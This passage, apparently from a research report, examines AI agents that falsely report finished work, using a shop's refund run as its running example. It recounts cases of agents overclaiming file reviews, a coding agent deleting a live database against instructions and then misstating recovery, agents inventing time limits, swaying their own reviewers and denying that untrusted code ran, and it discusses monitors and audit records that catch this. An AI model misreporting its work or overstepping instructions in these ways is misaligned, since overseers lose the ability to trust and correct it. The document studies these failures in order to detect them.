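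The missed defects result from incomplete reading, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the most defects, 76.8%, for the same reason, but their readers knew the review was incomplete and could arrange for the rest to be checked. Even the agents that opened every file missed about a third of the defects, so a truthful "I opened every file" is not good evidence that the files are sound.

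In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 reported that it had read a billing service's full source code, although it had opened only 41 of the 100 files. It found none of the four planted flaws, including one that let the service store customers' full card numbers and return them on request. A manager relying on that report would have had no reason to delay the release.

Sometimes the report makes the defect harder to find. In a further check, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty mathematical proof and asked it to sign off on the proof. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. A mathematician who read only the report would see a valid argument.

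A false report can also persuade people to give up on something that could be saved. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no further changes, then told him that rolling the database back would not restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data, which he would have lost permanently if he had believed the agent.

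There is little direct evidence on how often people look beyond an agent's summary, such as "all 400 refunded". Wang and colleagues cite two relevant studies, though neither measures this directly. In one, a controlled study, 36 people supervising a coding agent were confident in its work but missed defects that produced no error. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault in that particular piece of work. The other study covers 86 systems in actual use, of which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. If the 36 participants are typical, many of those systems depend on human checks that are weaker than the reviewers believe.

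Most of the harm that people notice is modest. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 90.5% of the episodes wasted developers' effort and reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. A developer who is told that a website is live and then finds that it isn't will be annoyed and ask the agent to try again. This is a strong argument against checking every line of every report when people are working alongside an agent on code they can restore.

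The figure is less reassuring for unattended chains of agents. It covers every kind of misbehaviour in the study, not just misreporting, and includes only episodes that a developer noticed and objected to. In an unattended chain, there may be nobody to object, and the next step may be a payment or a message to a customer, which restoring an earlier version of the code would not undo.

### The arithmetic of a chain

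In the customer-service data, about 7% of the agents' claims of success were false. Suppose that a job passes through five handoffs, that each passes on a claim of success, and that each claim has a 7% chance of being false, whatever happened at the others. The chance that at least one false report enters the chain is

1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 30%

Now suppose that a check at every handoff catches and corrects 80% of the false reports. The chance that a false report gets through a given handoff falls to 0.07 × 0.2 = 1.4%, and the chance for the whole chain is

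1 − 0.986⁵ ≈ 7%

With these checks, the five-step chain is about as reliable as a single unchecked report.

Both results assume that the reports are independent, which real ones are not. False reports may share a cause, such as a payment system that is down all night or a model that misreads the same instruction at every stage, and they then tend to occur together in the same few runs. This lowers the chance of at least one false report below 30%, but a run that has one is likely to have several. As long as each handoff has a 7% rate overall, the chance must lie between 7%, if the five reports are always all true or all false, and 35%, if no run ever contains two false reports.

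Later agents also build on what earlier ones pass to them. *Maat* (2026), which proposes a system of checks between agents, gives the example of an invented discount that becomes an incorrect invoice. In another of its examples, a wrong insurance amount becomes a payout with a formal explanation. Passing on a false report does not change the chance of a first false report, but it increases the damage. Each later agent produces work that fits the error, so the whole becomes more coherent and convincing as it moves further from the truth. Early errors have more time to spread, and in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the typical error entered less than a fifth of the way through.

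A second check helps only by catching false reports that the first one missed. If each check catches 80% of false reports and their errors are unrelated, the two together miss 4%. But if both rely only on the report, they may well miss the same false reports, and then the second check adds nothing.

The 7% rate is the biggest source of uncertainty. Five handoffs give a 2% chance of at least one false report at the telecom tasks' 0.4% rate, and a 47% chance at the retail tasks' 12% rate. In the file reviews, about 63% of the reports that mentioned no gap came from incomplete reviews, so a single handoff there is riskier than five in retail. A team that wants to use this formula should measure its own rate first.

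The arrangement of the agents also affects how well a system copes with faulty messages. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment of 29,000 runs in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. Systems that passed work along a line or down a hierarchy completed about 3% of their tasks when messages were faulty. Systems in which the agents communicated as equals completed 53%, because the correct information could arrive by another route. In 21% of the failures, there was no sign of a problem at the time. The refund workflow is arranged in a line, and the parent's report is the only information passed along it.

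### The 28 unpaid customers

A week after the refund run, one of the 28 customers finds no refund in her bank account and writes to the shop. A support agent opens her shop account and sees a closed ticket and the note "Refund issued". It replies, sensibly given what it can see, that the money is on its way and can take ten days to arrive. It then adds its own note, "Customer asked about refund; confirmed as issued."

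When she writes again, the next support agent finds two matching notes. The second was copied from the first, and both derive from a subagent that had reported some timeouts, but they look like independent confirmation. The agent therefore seems to have more reason than before to believe the shop has paid her, and it suggests she contact her bank. The bank has no record of a payment. By now she may have spent more time on the refund than it is worth, and she either disputes the original charge or gives up.

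Meanwhile, the manager has copied "400 refunds" into a monthly summary, and somebody else has cited the summary as evidence that the automated workflow clears its queue overnight. The shop may well give the agent more work as a result.

The missing refunds have been visible in the payment ledger since the first night. If the customer's dispute reaches the finance staff, someone will search for her name, find no refund and pay her within minutes. But her case looks like a single missed payment, and the other 27 customers will keep waiting unless somebody compares all of that night's requests with the ledger.

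## Getting a more accurate report from the agent

If the refund agent had written "372 of 400 refunded, 28 still unpaid", the second agent would have had no reason to close those 28 tickets. Ways to get reports this accurate more often range from rewording a prompt to retraining the model, but a remedy for one cause of inaccuracy can leave others in place.

### Why reports go wrong

The most common explanation is that training rewards work that looks finished. Developers improve agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a person, a program or another model grades the agent's attempts at a task, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A grader that is given only a convincing summary can't tell whether the work was finished. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a grader may even score a false "I read all 240 proofs" higher than an honest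 "I read 74", in which case training would penalise the admission.

OpenAI has given a similar account of its own models. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) states that models may learn to lie about completing a task because doing so earns a high reward. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI can inspect its own graders, so its diagnosis deserves more weight than an outsider's, though less than an experimental result would.

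Ryan Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay based mainly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The parts the agents skipped tended to be the harder ones, where software couldn't easily check the result. He guesses that training had rewarded them for avoiding visible failures and not mentioning what they had skipped. He calls this explanation speculative and doesn't think the agents were deliberately sabotaging the work.

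One experiment shows that training with a poor grader can lead a model to make false statements about its work. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), researchers trained a model on writing tasks that required an exact number of words in each sentence, using a grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. Its scores from the grader rose while its true accuracy fell. The experiment does not show how many false reports in ordinary work have this cause.

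Smyth and colleagues offer another explanation, also untested. If training tasks were short enough that models always did the work they reported, doing the work and reporting it done would have earned the same reward. A model could have learned either habit, and nobody would see the difference until it was given a long, tedious job. Commercial pressure may also matter. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Amazon scientist who believes that developers have pushed models to be concise to save money, and that models pushed too far do less than users ask. That could explain why an agent in a case Nolan describes opened only 11 of 80 files, but not why it then reported all 80 done.

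An agent may also misreport a long job because the early steps have dropped out of its context window, the limited text it can work from at once. This can't explain the commercial models' results in OverclaimBench, where the largest collection of files would have filled only 76% of the smallest context window. Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 declare a job finished just before it ran out of room, but he suspects it had learned to stop early rather than forgotten its earlier steps.

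The best-tested cause of inaccurate reports is faulty information given to the agent. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared misleading and clear wording in the output of agents' tools. With misleading wording, agents overclaimed in 62% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of defect. Clear wording cut the rate to 8% for errors about scope, 0% for completeness and 20% for uncertainty. It barely helped when the user wanted an identifier that the output did not contain. Agents still overclaimed in 94% of those answers, for example by offering a different identifier.

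Many errors are easiest to fix by changing the tool rather than the agent. If the payment system replies "request received" to a refund call that later times out, even a careful agent may count the refund as completed.

### Changing what the agent has to write

Telling an agent to be honest takes almost no effort and often helps. Guo and colleagues gave agents tasks with unreadable or irrelevant files. When the agents were told not to guess or simulate, and to report problems promptly, the share of runs in which they hid the problem fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for a DeepSeek model, from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5, and from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi K2.

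An instruction to be honest may do nothing if the agent has another goal that conflicts with it. *Trilemma* (2026) tested agents that could argue for what an employee wanted only by misleading someone, revealing a confidential reason or refusing to explain. Without a paragraph asking for honesty, 30 agents made false claims, and with one, 28 did. The number that acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false fell from 21 to 12, so the lies became harder to spot by reading the reasoning.

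Asking an agent to fill in a form can work better than just asking it to be open about failures. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 invented tasks in which a necessary tool had visibly failed. They compared ordinary instructions, an added instruction to be open about failures, and a form with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. Human annotators judged all 3,600 responses. The table shows how often each model falsely reported success.

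| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to be open about failures | Four-field form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

The share of useful responses rose from 74.9% with ordinary instructions to 98.8% with the form, so the models did not achieve this by refusing to help. But much of the improvement came on prompts that encouraged a false report. Under ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nemotron Super 3 together falsely reported success 85% of the time when the prompt forced them to choose an answer, but almost never when the prompt was neutral. Every task involved a failed tool, so the experiment can't show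 whether the form would make agents doubt work that had succeeded.

The failures were also easy to see, unlike a file that an agent never opened. A field for unfinished work may not help much with unopened files, since OverclaimBench's prompts already asked agents how they had scoped their reviews.

The wrong form can make reports worse. When Guo and colleagues removed the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, the share of hidden failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' result, because a multiple-choice answer has no place for "I couldn't open the file". A workflow that accepts only "success" and a number has the same defect. For the refund run, a better form might look like this:

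| Field | Correct entry for the refund run |
|---|---|
| Status | Incomplete: 372 of 400 requests refunded |
| Evidence | The payment system's reply for each refunded request, with its place in the transcript |
| Not done or uncertain | The numbers of the 28 unpaid requests and of the 3 requests paid twice |
| Next action | Keep the 28 tickets open; ask finance about the 3 duplicates |

The form counts requests, not refund calls, and gives the next agent an instruction it can follow.

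Asking an agent to cite the tool result behind each claim lets a reader go straight to the evidence. OpenAI trained an early version of its Codex agent to link to the files it changed and the commands it ran, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025). But a real result may not support the claim it is cited for. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of a program produced the required output, but the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run. A link to the last run would have shown a real success for a different version of the program.

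Agents' admissions of failure or partial completion seem much more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, nine reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 admissions did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a form that draws out more admissions gives readers information they can act on.

### Going over the work again

A follow-up question may get a more accurate report when the first one is too favorable. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted immediately that it hadn't. An unattended workflow can ask the same question automatically, but he found this hard to make reliable. An exit checklist helped somewhat. He then had the harness keep the agent running until it wrote a set sentence confirming that it had finished the checklist, but the agent sometimes wrote the sentence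 when it was false. It also invented time limits to justify stopping. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist wasted so much effort that the overall results got worse. These are one researcher's experiences on difficult tasks, and he gives no counts.

An agent can also admit to things it didn't do. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits that their developers had not trained them to have. On four such traits, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed falsely in 17.5% to 20% of answers, and two Qwen models in at most 2.5%. Those questions were about general tendencies, not a finished job, but leading questions carry a similar risk at work. Greenblatt found that an agent asked to look for issues sometimes took this as a hint that there was one. "List every request without a successful refund reply" is a safer prompt than "Are you sure you finished?"

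Another option is to have a model that took no part in the work write the report from the transcript. The closest measure of this approach is Anthropic's coding-summary test, in which the model had not done the work it summarized. Claude Fable 5 was dishonest in 4.6% of those summaries, according to Digital Applied, but the failures were easy to see.

A fresh model can also check an existing report against its transcript, and it does so more accurately with specific instructions. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 419 real coding reports and the records behind them. When they asked it only to find unfaithful claims, it scored about 80% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms. It scored 93% when they also told it which kinds of mismatch to look for, such as evidence that belonged to a different claim.

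A model that judges reports also needs to be capable enough to use the transcript. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 judged reports better when it could read the whole transcript. GPT-4o-mini, however, did worse on one of the agents with the transcript than with only the final answer and files. They suspect that tool errors and abandoned drafts distracted it.

A fresh model can also be misled by the first agent's account. Greenblatt's reviewing models were often partly persuaded by misleading write-ups, and agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the review more lenient. It is therefore safer for the harness to start the fresh model and withhold the original report and commentary from it. The model would still depend on the tool results, so it would miss any refunds that the payment system accepted and then dropped.

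### Training models to admit failure

The remaining remedies require access to the model itself, so most companies can get them only by choosing a different model. One is to train the model on tasks that can't be completed. OpenAI did this for codex-1, a version of o3 built for its Codex agent, because in early tests the agent often reported success on impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist.

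OpenAI's researchers altered real coding environments and created artificial ones, removing key files or supplying a different project from the one in the task. They penalised the model for results that didn't match its actions and rewarded it for correctly acknowledging what was missing. On artificial tasks similar to those it had trained on, the share of runs in which the agent correctly said it couldn't finish rose from 15% to 85%.

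Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI also used infeasible tasks to correct o3's false claims. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 only 9%. But in Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 still hid the problem in 62.5% of runs with broken file tools and 75% of runs with an irrelevant file.

The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after OpenAI adopted this remedy. Of the 219 reviews they left incomplete, they claimed a full review in 48.4% and were misleading in 93.6%. Nobody has tested a GPT-5.6 model without the training, so these results don't show that it was useless. The models probably still overclaimed because training on impossible tasks rewards a model for reporting that it couldn't do something, whereas the reviewing agents could have opened every file and had to report that they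 hadn't.

Confession training tries to elicit that second admission. After the model answers, it receives a separate request to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties. A grader scores this confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on the task can therefore keep the reward for its answer and also be rewarded for admitting that it cheated.

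*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model probably won't learn to cheat on the confession too. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding task has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training will favour the trick. If denying the trick also has a 50% chance of fooling the grader of the confession, an honest confession is still the better choice as long as that grader accepts it more than half the time. This is likely because the model can point to exactly what it did. The word-counting experiment supports this argument. While the model was learning to deceive the weak grader in its answers, its confessions to the same grader became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures.

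OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all answers, not just the bad ones. If the model had misbehaved in 30% of the tests, it would have failed to confess in about one in seven of those cases.

Most of the missed confessions came from real confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This seriously limits the method's use in the refund run, because an agent that doesn't know it skipped 28 requests can't report them. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer honestly only the questions somebody thought to ask. The method can reveal misbehaviour but doesn't prevent it, and OpenAI describes it as a small-scale proof of concept.

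*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona in a removable set of extra weights. These are switched off while the model does its main work, so training the persona can't make the model worse at that work. Simpler methods may work well, since Anthropic compared methods of making models honest in 2025 and got its best results from general training against deception and from prompts that encourage honesty.

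### Reading the model's internal state

MCAIR, the system that Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, doesn't rely on the agent's words to detect a bad report. At each step of a task, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers. MCAIR combines the lists from the first step, the last two or three steps and the current step into one list, *z*, and calculates

risk = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*)

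The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from earlier runs that people labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the risk exceeds 0.5, the harness interrupts the agent and prompts it to check whether its evidence supports its progress, whether a tool failed and whether it needs to disclose a substitute source. A similar check takes place after the agent drafts the final report.

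Given one unfaithful run and one faithful run, MCAIR assigned the higher risk to the unfaithful one 91% to 93% of the time. The corrections also greatly reduced the share of unfaithful reports:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Neutral prompt with MCAIR | Honesty prompt | Honesty prompt with MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B-it | 57.9% | 19.3% | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.6% | 16.4% | 33.1% | 9.8% |

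In the best case, about one report in ten was still unfaithful. Xu and colleagues tested only small open models, on tasks based on Guo and colleagues' set, and a customer who rents a commercial model can't normally read its internal state. Their measure also ignores agents that finish a task but don't say so, so the corrections might make some agents too cautious without affecting the score. If an agent issued a refund but didn't report it, a later agent could pay the customer again.

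### If reports keep improving

Several measures of honesty have improved quickly, and with enough progress, checking reports might come to seem unnecessary. OpenAI estimates that deceptive responses in conversations typical of real ChatGPT use fell from 4.8% with o3 to 2.1% with GPT-5. In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost eliminated. He was much less hopeful about work that even experts find hard to check.

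An agent may also be the only source of some information the reader needs. The payment ledger can show that 28 refunds are missing, but not whether the agent suspected fraud or lost its connection. Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model can draw on its internal state from the original task, including reasoning it never wrote down. They have not yet measured how much access to that state improves its confessions.

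There are reasons to treat such explanations cautiously. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour from a description of a situation. The predictions correlated only weakly with what the models did (0.04 to 0.22), and the models understated their harmful behaviour. This evidence is indirect, because predicting behaviour is different from explaining a finished job. In *Trilemma*'s main experiment, 20 agents acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false but made it anyway, and 18 of them had argued the doubt away before they sent the claim. An agent can therefore leave out a doubt that the reader needs to know about.

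Even if agents reported much more honestly, the reader would still have to find the false reports. About 7% of the success claims in Advani's customer-service data were false. If a remedy cut the share of failures reported as successes by 90% and the agents failed just as often, about 0.75% of success claims would be false, or one in 133. A shop that received one such claim each night would get a false one every four or five months, and the manager would still have to check the payment ledger to identify it.

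## Choosing a second record for each kind of claim

The manager could check the claim "all 400 refunded" by reading the transcript, querying the payment ledger or asking another agent to review the job. Some of these checks give better evidence than others. Financial auditors face a similar choice because much of what they learn about a company comes from the company itself. Their standards rank the kinds of evidence they can use.

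### How auditors rank evidence

Auditors of US public companies follow *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It generally ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company above evidence that comes only from inside the company. It also ranks evidence that auditors obtain directly above evidence they obtain indirectly, and original documents above copies. A company's own records are more reliable when the company has effective controls over them.

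Auditors may also question the company's staff, but the answers are not sufficient evidence by themselves. An agent's report is much like one of those answers. Under the standard, more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. If the manager asks the refund agent three times whether it finished, the three answers still come from one source.

The international standard, ISA 500, ranks evidence in nearly the same way. Its Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), cautions that such rankings have important exceptions. For example, an independent source may be unreliable if it isn't knowledgeable. A customer is independent of the refund agent, but if she hasn't checked her bank account, she is a less reliable source on her refund than the shop's own ledger.

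The IAASB is revising ISA 500. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), an Australian consultation paper, says the August 2026 draft would require auditors to evaluate the reliability of information, not just consider it. The draft lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as attributes to weigh. The final text is due in the last quarter of 2027, according to the target in IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026), so the existing standard still applies.

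### Four tests of a second record

Neither standard mentions AI agents in its ranking, but the same reasoning suggests four questions to ask about any record of an agent's work:

1. Who writes it?
2. Who can change it?
3. Does it show the effect of an action, or only the attempt?
4. Would it be wrong for the same reason as the report?

Who writes the record matters most when the fault is an omission. Even a careful reading of an agent's list of refunds won't reveal a refund that the agent left out. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove a version of this in a formal model of record-keeping. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises the result: a record that only the audited party writes cannot establish that nothing was omitted. Who counts as the audited party depends on who is checking. The shop's manager can treat the harness's transcript as independent, but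 to an outside auditor examining the shop, the harness is one of the shop's own systems.

An independently written record is still weak if the agent can edit it. A refund agent with administrator rights over the payment database could alter the ledger, accidentally or deliberately. Zhao and colleagues point out that even a tamper-evident log may be incomplete.

The difference between attempt and effect is central to *VeriCUA*, a system for checking whether agents that operate computers have finished their tasks. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that an action log records an attempted edit, while reading the file can show whether the edit was saved. They label the agent's intentions and claims "asserted" and observations of the resulting state "attested". The checker can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but cannot establish from it alone that the agent met a requirement. In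 the refund run, the refund call is an attempt, and a reply of "accepted" shows only that the payment system received the request. The ledger entry shows an effect in the shop's systems, and the credit on the bank statement is the effect the customer cares about.

Two records can have different writers and still share an error. The unpaid customer's account had two matching notes, but a support agent had copied the second from the first. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, warns that errors become correlated when the model that did the work is also the only one evaluating it.

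Writing the checking software separately reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) describes a checker written in a different programming language from the software it checks. The two share no code for deciding whether a goal has been met, but the paper does not claim that the checker is independent of the written specification both programs follow. If the shop's written rules wrongly exclude some customers from refunds, an agent and a checker that follow those rules will miss the same customers.

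### What each record can prove

The table applies the four questions to the records most likely to be available.

| Record | Who writes it | Could the agent change it? | What it shows | How it could share the report's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The harness | Only if it can reach the stored file | Tool calls and the replies to them | A tool gave a misleading reply |
| Logs of the systems touched | The database, payment system or cloud service | Only with sufficient rights over the log | Effects inside that system | The system correctly logged a wrong instruction |
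| Fresh reading of the end state | Whoever makes the query | It could alter the state before the reading | What is true at that moment | The query uses the agent's own faulty list |
| Tests run by a separate system | The testing system | It may be able to edit the tests | How one version behaves on those tests | The tests contain the agent's misunderstanding |
| Receipt from the other party | The customer, bank or supplier | Yes, if the agent passes it on | What that party received or accepted | The other party relied on the agent's message |
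| Second agent's review | Another model | It could influence the reviewer's instructions | An opinion, plus any evidence the reviewer cites | The report persuaded the reviewer |

The transcript is usually the best record of what an agent did with its tools. It can show whether the agent opened a file or ran a command. But if the agent runs a program, the transcript shows the command and the printed output, which may not cover everything the program did.

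An independent log of file changes can fill that gap. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on 15 models a routine data-processing task in a folder that also contained an untrusted file. If the code in that file ran, it wrote a harmless marker to disk. A monitor outside the agents' environment logged every file creation, change, deletion and rename.

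The untrusted code ran in 62 of the 90 trials, and in 49 of those 62, no final report mentioned the problem. In the other 13, the agent reported the problem, but in three of these it denied that the code had run. The logs for those three trials showed 2, 6 and 19 runs. In 46 of the 62 trials, the agent had at some point written something that showed it was aware of a risk, so ignorance doesn't explain all the omissions.

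The folder's final state could also mislead. Agents deleted the marker in six of the 62 trials and overwrote it in four. In another trial, the code never ran, but the agent had saved its own report where the marker would have been. The researchers could tell these cases apart because they had both the commands and a history of every file change. They used a single harness, a small machine with no network access and only six trials per model, so three false denials in 62 trials is not a rate to expect in ordinary work.

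The log of a payment system or database is better evidence of an effect than the agent's transcript, but only for effects within that system. It won't show requests that never arrived. It may also fail to identify who acted, because agents that share a service account are hard to tell apart, according to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine.

To find an omission, a reader also needs a list of what should have happened. Under ISA 500, an auditor who suspects that a company has left debts out of its books should look at evidence such as unpaid invoices and later payments, because testing the recorded debts won't reveal the missing ones. In the same way, tracing the 375 ledger entries back to requests would reveal the three duplicate payments but wouldn't identify the 28 unpaid customers. To identify them, the manager has to start from the 400 requests, using a list exported from the ticket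 system rather than one the agent compiled.

Checking the end state afresh gives the most direct evidence of a result. In a small test of browser agents, an agent running Llama-3.3-70B had to log in to a practice website. After submitting the login form, it correctly concluded from the appearance of a "Logout" link that the login had worked. It then logged itself out by clicking that link and reported a successful login. Anyone who read only as far as the agent's stated reason would have accepted the run, because the reason was sound.

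After the agent stopped, the harness caught the error by checking the page against a condition that was set before the run and never shown to the agent. In 34 of 89 runs, the agent reported success when the login had failed. Two other models made no such error in 20 runs each. One person ran the whole test, so it is better as an illustration than as a measure of how often agents make this error.

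Sun, Yu and colleagues compared two ways of judging an agent's run. In one, a model judged the recording of the run. In the other, *VeriCUA*, a model could also inspect the machine's screen, files and databases after the agent had stopped. On Android tasks, *VeriCUA* accepted 7.7% of failed runs as successes, compared with 15.4% for the recording alone. On desktop tasks, it accepted 13.9%, compared with 27.9%.

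Some of this improvement came from counting runs without a verdict as rejections. *VeriCUA* gave no verdict on 18% of the Android runs and 22% of the desktop runs. The same Gemini model performed the tasks and did both kinds of checking, so the improvement came from the method and the extra evidence, not from a more capable checker.

Checking the end state doesn't show how it came about. If the manager finds a refund on Tuesday, someone in finance may have issued it on Monday. *Task-State Governance* (2026) therefore requires visible evidence that the agent made the intended change, so that an agent can't claim credit for something that was already true.

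Having a separate system run the tests is similar to what auditors call reperformance, in which they independently repeat a procedure that the company's staff carried out. It can show whether a particular version of a program passes a particular set of tests, but not whether the program has faults that those tests don't cover. The system has to test the delivered version, because the agent may have tested a different one, as happened in *AgentSWE*. It should also use tests that the agent couldn't edit.

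A receipt from the other party can show an effect outside the company's systems, such as money arriving at a bank. Auditors call this a confirmation, and *AS 1105* defines it as a written response sent directly to the auditor. If the company passes on electronic information from an outsider, a newer rule requires the auditor to find out how the company received and handled it, and to test either whether the company modified it or whether the company's controls over it work. According to the PCAOB (2025), the rule applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. If an agent pastes a supplier's confirmation into its report, that confirmation needs similar care. Getting it from the supplier or the mail server is safer.

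The other party may also affect what the agent reports. In Advani's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system, agents falsely reported success in 3% of failed runs. The rates were 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, where only the agent could change the system. Ambiguous closing messages can't explain the gap. They made up 18% of the telecom failures, so counting them all as false claims of success would raise the telecom rate to only about 21%.

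But with only one such domain, the comparison does not isolate the cause. Agents also failed fewer of the telecom tasks, 11% compared with 22% in each of the other domains. It's unclear how the customer's access would have reduced false reports. The customer may have told the agent that the phone still didn't work, so the agent knew about the failure before it wrote its closing message. If so, an unattended workflow would get the same benefit only if the agent received the result of a check before it reported.

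A second agent's review is an opinion unless it is based on a record. Advani asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether agents had completed their customer-service tasks. Given a false success and a real one, the best combination of model and instructions rated the false one as more doubtful only 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Adding the full task specification did not raise this figure. The models tended to treat confident language as evidence of completion. Newer models may do better, but this result is a reason not to count a reviewer's "looks complete" as a second record.

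Most of Advani's judges had the transcript, so giving a reviewer a record is not enough. The reviewer also has to tie its verdict to particular evidence in it. In *VeriCUA*, each finding must cite a check the reviewer ran, and the harness rejects any citation that doesn't match one. A manager can then open the file or ledger entry and see whether it supports the finding.

It also matters who appoints the reviewer. When auditors use the work of a specialist the company employs or hires, *AS 1105* requires them to assess whether the company could significantly affect the specialist's judgement. The same caution is needed when the first agent started and instructed the reviewing agent.

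### Which record settles which claim

| Claim | Record that settles it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "I read every file" | The tool results in the transcript, compared with a list of files that the agent did not make | Whether the agent used what it read |
| "Tests pass" | A run by a separate system on the delivered version, with tests the agent couldn't edit | Faults that the tests don't cover |
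| "The refund was issued" | The payment ledger, compared with the original list of requests | Whether the money reached the customer |
| "I changed nothing else" | A comparison of everything the agent could change, before and after, plus logs of changes during the run | Changes in places that neither covers |
| "The user approved" | An approval that a separate system recorded before the action, for that exact action | What the user understood |

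The entry in the right-hand column is worth recording with the result of any check. *Record Sufficiency* requires the record of a decision to state what it does not establish. If a ticket is marked "refund in ledger; bank credit not checked", the next support agent can see that they shouldn't tell the customer her money has arrived.

"I changed nothing else" is probably the hardest of these claims to check, because it covers everything the agent could have touched. *Task-State Governance* narrows the claim to certain fields named in advance and has a separate verifier confirm from fresh screenshots that their values are the same. This misses changes to any other field. Comparing the system before and after the run covers more, but misses anything the agent changed and then put back, so the reader also needs a log of changes. It is often easier to restrict what the agent can alter. If the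 refund agent has no access to customers' addresses, nobody needs to check whether it changed one.

It is easy to check the claim "the user approved" against the wrong record. Zhao and colleagues describe an invented case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks a confirmation in the chat window. The agent's log contains the confirmation and the mail system's log shows the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and document.

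If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts a claim about every email. The click shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under the user's account. For another email in the same case, the server's log shows that the user approved that recipient and that exact file four seconds before the mail system delivered it. These records come from different systems and agree, so they are enough to establish that the user approved that email before it was delivered. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece similarly recommends that a separate policy layer, not the model, decide whether to allow an action and record the decision.

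For a third email, a data migration has destroyed the server's log for the relevant hour. Zhao and colleagues call the claim about this email undecidable and name the missing record. Such a gap gives a manager no evidence either way about whether the agent did something wrong.

Some claims need to be more precise before anyone can choose a record to check them against. Zhao and colleagues require an auditable claim to specify the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "All 400 refunded" leaves most of this out. A better version is: "By 8 a.m., the payment ledger shows exactly one completed refund, for the amount requested, for each of the 400 requests exported from the ticket system at 6 p.m." If the amounts are correct, 369 requests pass. The 28 unpaid requests fail, and so do the three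 that the agent paid twice, which might have counted as successes under the original wording.

Some claims can't be made precise enough for a record to settle. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent must not disclose identifying information. The mail system can supply the exact text the agent sent, but someone still has to judge whether a reader could identify the customer from it. A second agent's review may help, as long as the reviewer sees the text itself and whoever relies on the review treats it as an opinion.

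## Capturing the audit trail and protecting it from change

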